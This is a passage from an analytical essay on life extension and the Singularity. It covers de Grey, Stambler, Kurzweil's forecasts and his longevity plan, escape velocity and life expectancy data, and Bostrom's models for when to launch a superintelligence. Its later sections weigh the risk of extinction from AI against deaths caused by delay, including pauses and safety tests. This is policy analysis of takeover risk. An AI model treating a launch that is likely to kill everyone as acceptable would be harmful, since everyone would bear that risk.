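These careers show that organisers moved easily between the two causes. They don't show how many ordinary members did.

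### Repairing the body without a superintelligence

De Grey, a theorist of ageing then working in Cambridge, offered immortalists a plan that doesn't depend on the Singularity. He sees ageing as damage that the ordinary chemistry of life constantly produces. The body tolerates this damage for decades, but illness begins when too much has built up. De Grey proposes to clean it up at regular intervals, before it reaches that point. Treating the illnesses one by one comes too late, and stopping the damage at its source would mean redesigning a metabolism that nobody fully understands.

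He sorts the damage into seven kinds:

- cells that die and that the body doesn't replace;
- cells that should die and don't;
- mutations in the cell nucleus that lead to cancer;
- mutations in the mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy;
- waste inside cells;
- waste between cells;
- stiffening of the material that holds tissues together.

Each kind of damage needs its own treatment, such as stem cells to replace missing cells or enzymes to break down waste. Early treatments only have to keep people alive until better ones arrive, which is the idea behind longevity escape velocity.

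De Grey compares the body to a vintage car, which owners can keep running at a hundred years old with the same kind of maintenance that worked at fifty. The comparison illustrates his point about repair well, but the brain, unlike any part of a car, can't be replaced without losing the patient. Nobody has yet shown that repairing all seven kinds of damage makes people live longer. Still, his programme can make progress through ordinary experiments, and it could succeed even if AI never became more intelligent than people.

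The campaign against death continues. De Grey's former organisation, the SENS Research Foundation, became part of the Lifespan Research Institute in a 2024 merger. *Meet the Vitalists*, an article in *MIT Technology Review*, describes Nathan Cheng telling an audience of about 80 that defeating death should come above everything else in politics and society. Singularitarians gave the Singularity that priority. Some immortalists don't wait for technology. Cohen (2021) studied People Unlimited, a group whose members believe they are already physically immortal and continued to believe it after their founder died.

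### Preserving the person or changing everything

The historian Ilia Stambler argues in the introduction to *A History of Life-Extensionism in the Twentieth Century* that life extension is an aspiration and not a method, which explains how one movement could take in hormone treatments, cryonics and thinking machines. He calls people who hope to live 100 to 120 years moderate life-extensionists, those who hope for more radical life-extensionists, and those who see virtually no limit immortalists. All of them have taken up whatever science looked most promising at the time. In the 1910s and 1920s it was Eugen Steinach's operations to rejuvenate the glands. In 1926 Alexander Bogdanov opened an institute for blood transfusion, hoping to find a way to restore youth. On this view, superintelligence was the latest of these methods, and immortalists could drop it, as they had dropped the others,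 if it disappointed them.

In *Life-Extensionism as a Pursuit of Constancy*, Stambler (2015) also thinks the aspiration is conservative, because people who want to live longer want to preserve something, beginning with themselves and the people they love. Their ideal society would look much like the present one, with most of its institutions intact. He calls the outlook "anti-revolutionary, anti-catastrophic, anti-apocalyptic". Its followers have usually supported whatever government was in power, partly because opposing it would have meant losing public support for research.

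That is hard to reconcile with a Singularity, because someone who wants to keep their life has little reason to welcome an event after which, by definition, nobody can predict what life will be like.

Stambler's description best fits the immortalists he concentrates on, those of the first half of the twentieth century, who were mostly doctors and biologists trying to keep the body in balance. It fits Ettinger and Harrington less well. Ettinger wanted to be enhanced as well as cured, and Harrington called for what he described as a permanent revolution against imaginary gods. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Do You Want to Live Forever?*, the philosopher John Gray treats cryonics and the Singularity as forms of a single modern immortalism, and tries to discredit them by tracing their ancestry to Soviet attempts to remake humanity. That ancestry doesn't make them wrong, and grouping them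 together hides the difference between de Grey's repairs and a world run by machines.

Stambler finds the wish for constancy in Kurzweil, a well-known believer in the Singularity. Kurzweil regards a person as a pattern of information. He writes that the particles in his body turn over almost completely every month and only the pattern continues, so a machine could carry it on. The pattern may also grow, provided its core changes only gradually, much as someone can move files from an old computer to a new one and then add more. The same idea would settle the puzzle of the ship of Theseus, which would remain the same ship after its owners replaced every plank because its structure had lasted.

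Kurzweil supports this by quoting Vinge's remark that an enhanced person "would be everything the original was, but vastly more". The remark comes from a passage in which Vinge doubted that the original person would still be the one living, though Stambler takes its first half as a sign of constancy.

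## Why did Kurzweil tell readers to stay alive until the Singularity?

Kurzweil saw a person as a pattern that lasts only as long as something carries it. In 2005, his depended on a 57-year-old body. He expected machines to be able to take over within a few decades, so he had to stay alive until then. That year he published *The Singularity Is Near*, which gave "Singularity" its popular meaning. In it, he told readers that they too could survive this way if they lived long enough.

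### Accelerating returns

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it transforms human life irreversibly. He based this on what he called the law of accelerating returns, which holds that evolution uses each new capability to produce the next one sooner. He regarded technology as a continuation of evolution.

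Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade. At the pace of 2000, the progress of the 1990s would have taken about 10 years, that of the 1980s 5, that of the 1970s 2.5, and that of the whole twentieth century about 20. Progress in the decades of the twenty-first century would take 20, 40, 80 years and so on, or roughly 20,000 in all. He therefore claimed that this century would see about a thousand times as much progress as the last.

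Some of his evidence is weak. He took fifteen lists of milestones, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, and plotted how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one. The points lie close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. But people remember recent history in detail and the remote past only in outline, which would produce much the same line. Kurzweil replied that the pattern didn't depend on his own choice of events, but that doesn't answer the objection if everyone who compiles such lists has the same bias.

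His evidence from computing is much better. The amount of calculation a dollar could buy had grown exponentially for a century, through five kinds of hardware. In the Q&A on the website for *The Singularity Is Near*, he explained that when one kind approaches its limits, researchers come under pressure to find another. He admitted that nobody can predict which project will succeed, but compared technology to a gas, whose overall behaviour is predictable even though the path of each molecule isn't. The comparison makes his theory look stronger than it is, because physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the motion of its molecules, but nobody has derived the growth of computing from the behaviour of engineers.

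### Where 2045 comes from

Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2029, but he did not consider that the Singularity. He put the Singularity at 2045, when the machine intelligence created in a single year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* attributes this date largely to extrapolation from hardware, together with a guess about how much computation would disrupt society. The sum goes roughly like this:

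1. A brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. With the population rounded up to 10¹⁰, all human brains together perform 10²⁶.
2. A billion times that is 10³⁵.
3. If the world spends $10¹² on computers in a year, it gets 10³⁵ calculations per second only if $1,000 buys 10²⁶.
4. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ in the early 2030s, so the amount still has to grow a billionfold, which takes about thirty doublings.

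Thirty doublings between the early 2030s and 2045 means one about every five months. Kurzweil thought computing power was doubling about once a year, and at that pace the last doubling would come after 2060. He got an earlier date because he expected the doublings to speed up. The factor of a billion was also arbitrary, and a factor of a thousand would have given him a date well before 2045.

Kurzweil calculated the date from the price of hardware, so it has little to do with Good's intelligence explosion. He did expect that feedback loop, in which machine intelligence would redesign itself faster and faster until unenhanced people could no longer follow.

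### Becoming the machine

Kurzweil expected researchers to reach human-level AI by working out how the brain works. Robots the size of blood cells would then enter the brain through its capillaries and connect it to machines. A person's biological intelligence would stay about the same while their artificial intelligence doubled every year, so the artificial part would dominate by the 2030s. He wrote that there would be no distinction between human and machine after the Singularity.

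This makes the Singularity much less frightening than Yudkowsky's version. If people become the superintelligence, nobody has to work out how to make a separate mind care about them. But Kurzweil also expected machines that think on their own. When the website's imaginary questioner asks what would protect people from a pathological AI, he answers "a yet more intelligent AI". Asked what happens if that one is unfriendly too, Kurzweil says he has a strategy and refers readers to a chapter of the book.

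Kurzweil did worry about other dangers. He testified to the US Congress in favour of a crash programme to defend against engineered viruses, and thought society should give defensive technologies a higher priority. Like Yudkowsky, he opposed relinquishment because he thought it would drive research underground.

### A Singularitarian who need not do anything

Kurzweil defines a "singularitarian" as anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. Yudkowsky's earlier definition required action to make a good Singularity more likely. Someone who reads Kurzweil's book, thinks hard about it and starts exercising is therefore a singularitarian only in Kurzweil's sense. Kurzweil's definition also leaves out some people Yudkowsky's would include, such as a programmer who works on Friendly AI without ever thinking about her own future.

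The change follows from Kurzweil's theory. He pointed out that computing kept improving smoothly through the wars and depressions of the twentieth century. If two world wars didn't disturb the trend, one more activist probably won't either, but readers can still affect whether they live long enough to benefit from it.

His definition also leaves out Yudkowsky's principle of Globalism, so it includes people who want the Singularity only for themselves. But Kurzweil thought everyone would benefit, because information technologies are expensive and work badly at first, then become cheap and work well. The delay between these stages was about ten years in 2005, and he expected it to shrink to two or three.

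The Los Angeles Times' *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045* took "singularitarian" to mean a follower of a faith, a description Kurzweil rejects by pointing to his data. The reviewer's further objection, which turned out to matter most for medicine, was that technical changes look fast on paper but reach social life very slowly, if investors and the public want them at all.

### Three bridges

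In 2004 Kurzweil and the physician Terry Grossman published *Fantastic Voyage*, subtitled "Live Long Enough to Live Forever". They followed it in 2009 with *Transcend*. The books set out a plan in three stages, which they called bridges:

1. Readers start now with diet, exercise, supplements, medical tests and existing drugs, fitted to their own risks. This keeps most of them alive until biotechnology matures.
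2. Biotechnology switches harmful genes off, adds useful ones, and turns a patient's skin cells into young cells for other organs. Kurzweil expected this revolution to peak in the 2010s, when it would overcome most major diseases and dramatically slow ageing.
3. Nanotechnology and human-level AI do the rest. Tiny robots in the blood destroy germs, correct errors in DNA and reverse ageing. Eventually they scan the brain so that people can back it up.

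Kurzweil thought people who crossed the third bridge would be able to live as long as they wanted, which he distinguished from living forever.

The plan's great advantage over cryonics is that its first stage is worth doing even if the other two never come. Someone who gives up smoking and controls their blood pressure in order to reach the Singularity will probably gain some years even if it never happens. Supplements with no proven benefit are less likely to help, and Kurzweil for a time took more than a hundred pills a day.

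The plan's weakness is that each bridge has to last until the next one is ready. A healthy life might give a 60-year-old an extra decade, which is enough if biotechnology arrives ten years late but not if it arrives forty years late. Kurzweil's dates were therefore part of the medical advice, because readers needed them to know how long the first bridge had to last.

Kurzweil's own health is a fair example of the progress so far. In remarks collected on the web page *Ray Kurzweil*, he says that a recent drug has lowered his "bad" cholesterol to 10 and that he no longer worries about heart disease. He manages his diabetes with an external artificial pancreas. Both are real advances and may well have lengthened his life, but they control disease without slowing ageing.

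### What escape velocity means

Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. In the simplest model, a person has L years left, spends one each year and gets g back. The balance falls by 1 − g a year, so it runs out after L ÷ (1 − g) years. For someone with 25 years left, this gives:

| Years that medicine adds each year | Years until the balance runs out |
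| --- | --- |
| 0 | 25 |
| 0.2 | about 31 |
| 0.5 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 250 |
| 1.0 | never |

Most of the benefit comes close to escape velocity. Getting halfway there only doubles the time a person has left, while going from 90% of the way to 100% raises it from 250 years to no limit.

The model treats life expectancy like money in an account, but life expectancy is an average over people who die at different times. If medicine held someone's risk of death at 1 percent a year, roughly the risk at sixty in a rich country, their remaining life expectancy would never fall. But like Rose's animals that don't age, they would still die eventually. The model also leaves out whether the extra years are healthy, who can afford the treatment, and whether progress ever stops. A person who reaches escape velocity at 70 needs medicine to keep up the pace for the rest of their life.

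De Grey (2004) gave a more exact version of the argument in *Escape Velocity*. At the ages when most people die, the risk of death rises by about 10 percent with each year of age. If medicine cuts the risk at every age by about 10 percent a year, a person's chance of dying stays the same as they get older. He complained that the economists he was reviewing hadn't considered the risk falling by more than 2 percent a year.

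De Grey also estimated that if the first treatments add 30 percent to a healthy life, people will have about twenty years to wait for better ones. People who are already frail when the first treatments arrive would probably die before the next ones came, while people only slightly younger might never become frail. He calculated that if the 10 percent decline continued indefinitely, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. A small difference in age or health could therefore add centuries to a person's life, which is the best argument for Kurzweil's first bridge.

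But Kurzweil's advice depends on when treatments arrive as well as how they would work. De Grey thought effective treatments for people were at least 25 years away and might take 100.

### How fast is life expectancy rising?

In 2025, MIT News reported Kurzweil's forecast that by "roughly 2032" people would gain a full year of life expectancy for every year they lived. Current gains are far smaller.

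In *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) followed 450 regions of Western Europe from 1992 to 2019. In the 1990s, life expectancy at birth rose by about 100 days a year for men and 72 for women. By 2018–2019 the gains had fallen to 55 and 35 days, or about 0.15 and 0.10 of a year. National figures from before the pandemic are similar. *Indirect effects of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a comparison of 24 countries, found that Japanese women gained half a year between 2015 and 2019, American women 0.3 years and American men 0.2. Even Russian men, who gained the most and started from a low life expectancy, gained only 2.4 years, or 0.6 a year.

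These figures also overstate what an older reader gets. Life expectancy at birth rises when fewer children die, which doesn't help someone who is already sixty. It also assumes that a baby will face today's death rates at every age. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, avoided that assumption by following people born in the same year and forecasting the deaths still to come. In the best-performing of 23 rich countries, life expectancy rose by an average of 0.46 years with each successive birth year from 1900 to 1938. For people born between 1939 and 2000, six forecasting methods give a rise of only 0.22 to 0.29 years. If the earlier trend had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average, but under the new forecasts no birth year up to 2000 reaches that average.

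More than half of the slowdown comes from deaths before the age of five, which are now so rare that there is little left to gain. The number of those deaths is already known, so that part of the finding doesn't depend on a forecast. Some of the forecasting methods have been too pessimistic, underestimating how long people born between 1919 and 1938 lived. But Andrade and colleagues calculated that errors of that size would not explain the whole slowdown. Gains would still slow if death rates fell twice as fast as predicted.

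### Is there a limit?

The demographer S. Jay Olshansky has argued since 1990 that gains in life expectancy must slow down. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* describes his team's 2024 study of the eight longest-lived countries, the United States and Hong Kong from 1990 to 2019. Gains slowed in almost all of them. Even in Hong Kong, only 12.8 percent of girls and 4.4 percent of boys born in 2019 are expected to reach 100. Olshansky compares treating one disease after another to the game Whac-a-Mole, because the longer people live, the faster new diseases appear.

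The study's figures, as given in *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, support him. Raising women's life expectancy from 88 to 89 would take a fall of about 20 percent in deaths from all causes. A life expectancy of 110 would require curing or eliminating most of the major causes of death. *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished*, an essay on the same results, suggests that we "declare victory" in the pursuit of longer life.

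Other researchers dispute the claim of a general slowdown. The preprint *Human life expectancies are still rising* points out that the older, optimistic forecasts were about the life expectancy of whichever population leads the world each year. By that measure, the steady rise that began in 1840 continues. Bonnet and colleagues found something similar within Western Europe, where the leading regions kept gaining about two and a half months a year for men and one and a half for women. The slowdown was much worse in regions that were already behind. There is therefore no clear sign of a limit to life expectancy, but gains of a few months a year are still far below escape velocity.

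De Grey accepted the data but objected to the study's title, which calls radical life extension "implausible" in this century. He argued that the evidence shows only what happens without breakthroughs against ageing, and gives no reason to think that breakthroughs won't come. This is a fair criticism, and the study includes the caveat that such advances could raise the limits. The biologist Steven Austad, who bet Olshansky in 2000 that someone already born would live to 150, said the paper didn't affect the bet. Both men had always agreed that for Austad to win, there would have to be a breakthrough, probably by the middle of the century.

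Kurzweil is therefore betting that life expectancy will break from its past trend. If it kept to that trend, as he expects computing to do, it would never reach escape velocity.

### How have the forecasts done?

Kurzweil made enough dated forecasts in 2005 to allow a partial check.

| Forecast | Due | By 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A supercomputer performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second | About 2010 | Japan's K computer did it in 2011 |
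| $1,000 buys the same power | 2020 | Missed |
| Biotechnology overcomes most major diseases and dramatically slows ageing | 2010s | Missed |
| Researchers have effective models of the whole brain | Mid-2020s | Missed |
| Table-top machines make almost any product, and nanobots keep people healthy | 2020s | No sign of either |
| AI reaches human level | End of the 2020s | Open |

He was nearly right about supercomputers, but his price forecast was far off. When Science Friday interviewed him about his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he said the latest point on his chart was 135 billion calculations per second per dollar. At that rate, $1,000 would buy about 1.35 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, roughly a seventieth of what he had expected by 2020. He also said that the figure had grown 75-quadrillionfold in 81 years. That is about 56 doublings, or one every 17 months, where in 2005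 he had assumed about one a year. Over twenty years, the slower rate produces an increase of about 14,000-fold instead of a millionfold.

Kurzweil nevertheless told the programme that he was "right on that track" for 2029. He said that matching human ability would take about a trillion calculations per second, whereas in 2005 he had said ten quadrillion. If the two numbers measure the same thing, his estimate has fallen by a factor of ten thousand.

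His forecast for AI has held up much better than that calculation. He still expects AI to match the most skilled people in each field by 2029, according to PC Gamer. That date sounded eccentric in 2005, but some AI companies now use their systems for a substantial part of their own research. Forecasters still disagree by decades, partly because they use very different tests for human-level AI. If Kurzweil turns out to be right, it will be for a different reason than the one he gave. He expected scientists to understand the brain first and then copy its methods, but today's systems learned from enormous amounts of text and other data, and scientists still don't understand most of the brain.

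Medicine has advanced more slowly than Kurzweil expected. Reading DNA became as cheap as he predicted because sequencing is a matter of information, but testing a treatment on people isn't. His book describes a 2003 conference at which James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they wanted without gaining weight. Kurzweil answered that it would take five to ten years, since researchers had already done it in mice by blocking a single gene. Powerful weight-loss drugs arrived in the early 2020s, much sooner than Watson expected but well after Kurzweil's deadline, and they work mostly by reducing appetite rather than by letting people eat freely without gaining weight.

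Kurzweil has barely changed his main predicted dates. According to Nautilus, he now puts the Singularity some time in the 2040s, and The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* quotes his promise that people will extend their minds "many millions-fold by 2045". His date for escape velocity has slipped a little, from around 2030 for the most diligent people in the 2024 book to 2032 in Business Today (2026) and Ynetnews, which gives his current age as 78.

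To meet that date, medicine would have to go, within six years, from adding a month or two of life each year to adding twelve. Kurzweil expects AI to make this possible by replacing trials on people with simulated ones. Simulation could save a lot of time in choosing which drugs to test. But with simulated trials, as with the automated laboratories that Diamandis described, researchers would still have to wait for people to age.

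Strong AI may also arrive before the biotechnology that Kurzweil expected to keep people alive until then. If it does, readers will still be aging, and their chance of living longer will depend on what the AI does.

### Singularity University

In 2009 Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis opened Singularity University at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley to prepare future leaders for accelerating change. It was never an accredited university. Its first students spent a summer learning about fast-moving technologies such as AI and biotechnology, and planning ways to use them on the world's largest problems. The course suited Kurzweil's version of Singularitarianism, since students learned to use a trend they took for granted, while the Singularity Institute was still trying to decide what goals to give a machine.

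At the end of 2012, the Singularity Institute sold its name and its annual Singularity Summit to Singularity University. The university became a for-profit company and now, under the shorter name Singularity, mainly sells courses and events to executives.

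## Does the wish to end death give a reason to hurry?

Kurzweil told readers to live long enough to reach the Singularity. Activists could also try to bring the Singularity closer, so that more of the people now alive would reach it. The case for doing so is short:

1. About 150,000 people die every day.
2. A superintelligence that cared about people would prevent almost all of those deaths.
3. Every day of delay therefore costs about 150,000 lives.
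4. So people should build one as soon as they can.

Yudkowsky and Worley had both made this kind of argument. Unlike the survival argument of 2000, it doesn't depend on when nanotechnology arrives, so the failed nanotechnology forecast didn't undermine it.

The argument for hurrying doesn't need instant cures either. If a superintelligence took ten years to end ageing, starting a year later would mean finishing a year later, and a year's worth of people who could have lived would die. The argument is weakest at the condition in its second step. If hurrying makes it more likely that the machine kills everyone, the lives that speed saves have to outweigh the lives it puts at risk.

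### The simplest sum

At 150,000 deaths a day, about 55 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7 percent of the eight billion alive. Extinction would kill everyone. If every present life counts equally and nothing else counts, a year's delay is worthwhile when it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. For example, it would be worth waiting a year to lower the risk from 10 percent to 9, but not to lower it only to 9.5.

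When the risk is high, a smaller reduction in risk justifies a delay. If a launch has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, half of the people who die during the delay would have died anyway, so cutting the risk by about 0.35 percentage points is enough.

The sum treats a death at ninety as the same loss as a death at nine. That makes sense only if a superintelligence would have given both people the same very long life, as immortalists hope. If it would instead leave lifespans as they are, and people who die in a given year lose ten years on average while extinction would take forty from the average person, the bar drops to 0.7 × 10/40, or about 0.2 points. In this example, the belief that technology can end death makes the bar for delay four times as high.

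Nobody has measured how much a year of safety research lowers the risk, so the calculation can't determine whether to hurry. It does show that waiting does harm, but little enough that a modest gain in safety would outweigh it.

### Counting people who don't exist yet

Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, considered what happens to the argument when future lives count too. He began with what humanity loses for as long as it stays on Earth:

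- The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars.
- Advanced technology might get 10⁴² computing operations a second out of each star, and simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ or fewer.
- The supercluster could therefore support about 10³⁸ simulated people at a time. If each lives for a century, every second of delay in settling it costs about 10²⁹ lives.

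Even if we count only biological humans, at ten billion to a star, each second of delay in settlement loses more than ten trillion lives. This looks like an overwhelming case for speed, since bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than any charity.

Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years wastes only about 1 percent of the time available, while extinction wastes all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of more than ten million years. He argued that a utilitarian who wants as much well-being as possible, whoever enjoys it, can reduce ethics to "Minimize existential risk!" Existential risk here means the chance of a disaster that wipes out intelligent life from Earth or permanently ruins its prospects.

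On this view, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by at least a ten-millionth of a percentage point. The simplest calculation required a cut of 0.7 points, about seven million times as large. Both calculations can use the same facts about AI and medicine, and they differ only in whose lives they count.

Bostrom saw this and added a section on the *person-affecting view*, which holds that outcomes matter only through their effects on particular people. If nobody alive today will live to see the stars settled, each person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. He thought that would be a very large disaster, but comparable to world poverty and disease, so preventing it would not be the only thing worth working on.

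But he also thought it unreasonable to put the chance of a Singularity or a breakthrough against ageing within present lifetimes below 1 percent. People already born might then live for billions of years of subjective time, and even a small chance of that could outweigh everything else they stand to gain or lose. For someone who holds this view, he wrote, "it is crucial that extant people be saved", not just the species. They have to balance the risk that people die of old age against the risk that everyone dies in a catastrophe. He didn't try to work out the right balance.

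### Bostrom's surgery

Twenty-three years later, Bostrom (2026) asks in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when people now alive should want someone to launch a superintelligence if they care only about the length and quality of their own lives. He leaves out future generations and what he calls "arcane" matters, such as whether digital minds have moral status.

Bostrom compares building a superintelligence to heart surgery. A patient with advanced coronary disease has only a small chance of dying on any given day, but the risk adds up, and without a bypass they can expect to live for some months. The operation might kill them at once, but if it works they gain many years in better health. Other writers had compared building a superintelligence to Russian roulette, but someone who plays Russian roulette starts out healthy. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban, called their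 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

Both sentences may be true, but they describe different events. In the first, everyone dies together and humanity ends, while in the second, people die one at a time, as they always have, and their children carry on. The reply persuades only readers who already count nothing but the lifespans of people now alive, because only they can ignore this difference.

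### Where the 97 percent comes from

The simplest model in the paper offers a choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. It needs two numbers:

- **Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average.** Life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide, the median age is a little over 30, and Bostrom rounds the difference.
- **After a successful launch, they have 1,400.** In rich countries, healthy people in their early twenties have about a 0.07 percent chance of dying each year. If medicine kept everyone at that level, life expectancy would be 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years.

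Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, that is, if x is less than 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

At a 97 percent risk of death, people who launch can expect an average of 42 more years of life instead of 40. They will almost certainly all die that day, and the average is higher only because they have a 3 percent chance of living an average of 1,400 years. If a successful launch raised life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the tolerable risk would be 33 percent, so the 97 percent figure depends mostly on the 1,400 years. Bostrom considers 1,400 years a conservative estimate because it assumes no progress against accidents and no backup copies of minds.

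### When waiting makes the launch safer

Nobody faces a choice between now and never, so Bostrom next lets people wait while researchers make the system safer. Each year, people die at a constant rate m₀ = 1/40. After a successful launch the rate falls to m₁ = 1/1,400. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and shrinks at a continuous rate r. The best time to launch is then

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

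or at once if the formula gives zero or less. In plain terms, people should wait as long as another year of safety work adds more to their chances than another year of ordinary deaths takes away. Some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
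| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The yearly falls are relative, so a 10 percent fall takes a risk of 50 percent to 45 percent. The longest waits are in the middle rows of the table, because waiting barely lowers the risk if safety research achieves almost nothing, and a short wait is enough if the research works very fast.

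The constant death rate makes short delays look more than three times as deadly as they are. A rate of 1/40 means 2.5 percent of people die in each year of delay, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year. Most people who have 40 years left won't die for decades, whereas in the model they die at random from the first day. This makes no difference to the choice between now and never, but it matters for the recommended delays, most of which are short.

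If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the formula supports an immediate launch at any risk below about 19 percent, but using the actual death rate lowers that limit to about 6 percent. Far fewer people would die in the first years of waiting than the table implies, though deaths would speed up as today's population aged, making a very long wait more harmful.

### Is the thousandth year worth as much as the next one?

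So far, every year of life has counted equally, however distant. Economists often assume that people care less about the future, and Bostrom tries a discount rate of 3 percent a year, which makes a year of life 23 years from now count about half as much as this one. At that rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only 32.6 present years, and one of 40 years is worth 18.2. He also supposes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, and that each additional year adds less value than the one before.

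These changes don't all push in the same direction. The first two rows below are Bostrom's results for the choice between now and never, and the rest follow from his formulas:

| Assumptions | Highest tolerable risk |
| --- | --- |
| 1,400 years after success, all years equal | 97% |
| 60 years after success, all years equal | 33% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | about 44% |
| The same, with life after success twice as good | about 72% |
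| The same again, with diminishing value of extra years | about 61% |

Discounting alone cuts the tolerable risk by more than half. It is also hard to reconcile with immortalism, because someone who hardly cares about the next century has little reason to want to live for a thousand years.

A better future also cannot justify every level of risk, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it. With a 3 percent discount rate and a risk that falls by 10 percent a year, an immediate launch is never best if the risk is above about 34 percent, however good life would be afterwards.

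Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Under his formula for diminishing value, the flip is also a bad bet, but only narrowly. Without discounting, a person with 40 years left who followed the formula would take the flip if heads meant about 102 more years. Many people would still refuse, and for them the models allow too much risk. With this formula and a risk falling by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is often when the chance of killing everyone is still about one in five.

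Some people would go further and say that a life is complete at about seventy, so that more years add little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and accepts that it would favour much longer delays. He rejects the view because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients over eighty, more than two-thirds of whom would give up no more than a month of their remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study shows that old people value the time they have left, even in poor health, but it is much weaker evidence about whether life would be worth as much after eight hundred years as it is after eighty.

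### Swift to harbour, slow to berth

The more detailed models divide the wait into the years before anyone can build artificial general intelligence (*AGI*) and a deliberate pause between building it and releasing it widely. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply once researchers have the actual system to study. In his main scenarios, the risk falls by 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years and 25 percent for the next year, which together cut it nearly in half. The rate then drops to 5 or 10 percent a year for five years, and to 2 percent after that.

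The best pause usually ends when fast progress on safety ends. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, safety research lowers the risk by 5 percent a year until then, and an immediate launch would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. The best pause is 1.3 years. But if people could also build AGI faster, the best plan would be to skip all five years and then pause for the same 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

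The argument for pausing late is good if the burst of progress is real, but this is untested because no AGI exists yet. The argument for hurrying beforehand is weaker. In this scenario, skipping the five-year delay raises the risk at launch from about 20 percent to about 26. At the model's death rate, more people now alive come through safely on the fast plan, about 72 percent compared with 68 percent on the slow one. At the actual death rate, more come through on the slow plan, about 76 percent compared with 73. The deaths during the delay then no longer justify hurrying, though discounting and the better life afterwards still give some reason to.

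Bostrom then adds safety tests that a system with risk r fails with probability r. The best plan is then to launch if the tests keep going well and wait if they don't. In the same scenario, but with the starting risk unknown, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 percent to 17. The plan works only if the people in charge are willing to hold off when a test fails.

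He also lists ways a pause could backfire. It might come so early that people decide it was pointless, drive the work into secret military projects, or let better hardware accumulate so that progress jumps dangerously when work resumes. It might also become a permanent ban. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates the current lead at a few months, so a single company could not pause for the year or more that is often best in his models. A pause that long would require competitors or governments to cooperate, and he considers most forms of government action riskier. He does not rule out a short agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs, verified by inspectors.

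### Could medicine get there first?

In the simple model, people who don't build a superintelligence all die at the usual ages. Some readers called this a false choice, since medicine might defeat ageing anyway. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that medicine will give people the same 1,400 years. Life expectancy without superintelligence is then 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 1,400 = 176 years, and the tolerable risk falls from 97 percent to 87 percent. If the chance is 50 percent, the tolerable risk falls to 49 percent.

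Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing would justify waiting longer, and that even the prospect of one would help justify it. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, he writes, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch, because most of them could expect to be alive then. In one example from his tables, AGI is five years away, safety improves by 5 percent a year and the starting risk is 80 percent. The best pause is then 2.2 years at his usual death rate. If deaths fell to the level he expects after a successful launch, it would be 7.4 years, or 22 years with a discount rate of 1.5 percent.

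He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although the harm from delay depends on it. The record so far supports him, since life expectancy is rising by only a month or two a year. Other readers pointed out that he had left out cryonics, which would reduce the harm from delay if it worked, because people who died while waiting might be revived. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would make it best to wait longer. He thought there was a fair chance that current methods already preserve people well enough, but said that hardly anyone uses them.

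Worley and Anissimov had told their readers to leave life extension until later. But in Bostrom's models, people who age more slowly can wait longer for a safer machine, so anyone who wants more time for safety research also has a reason to support research on ageing.

### Who agreed to the operation?

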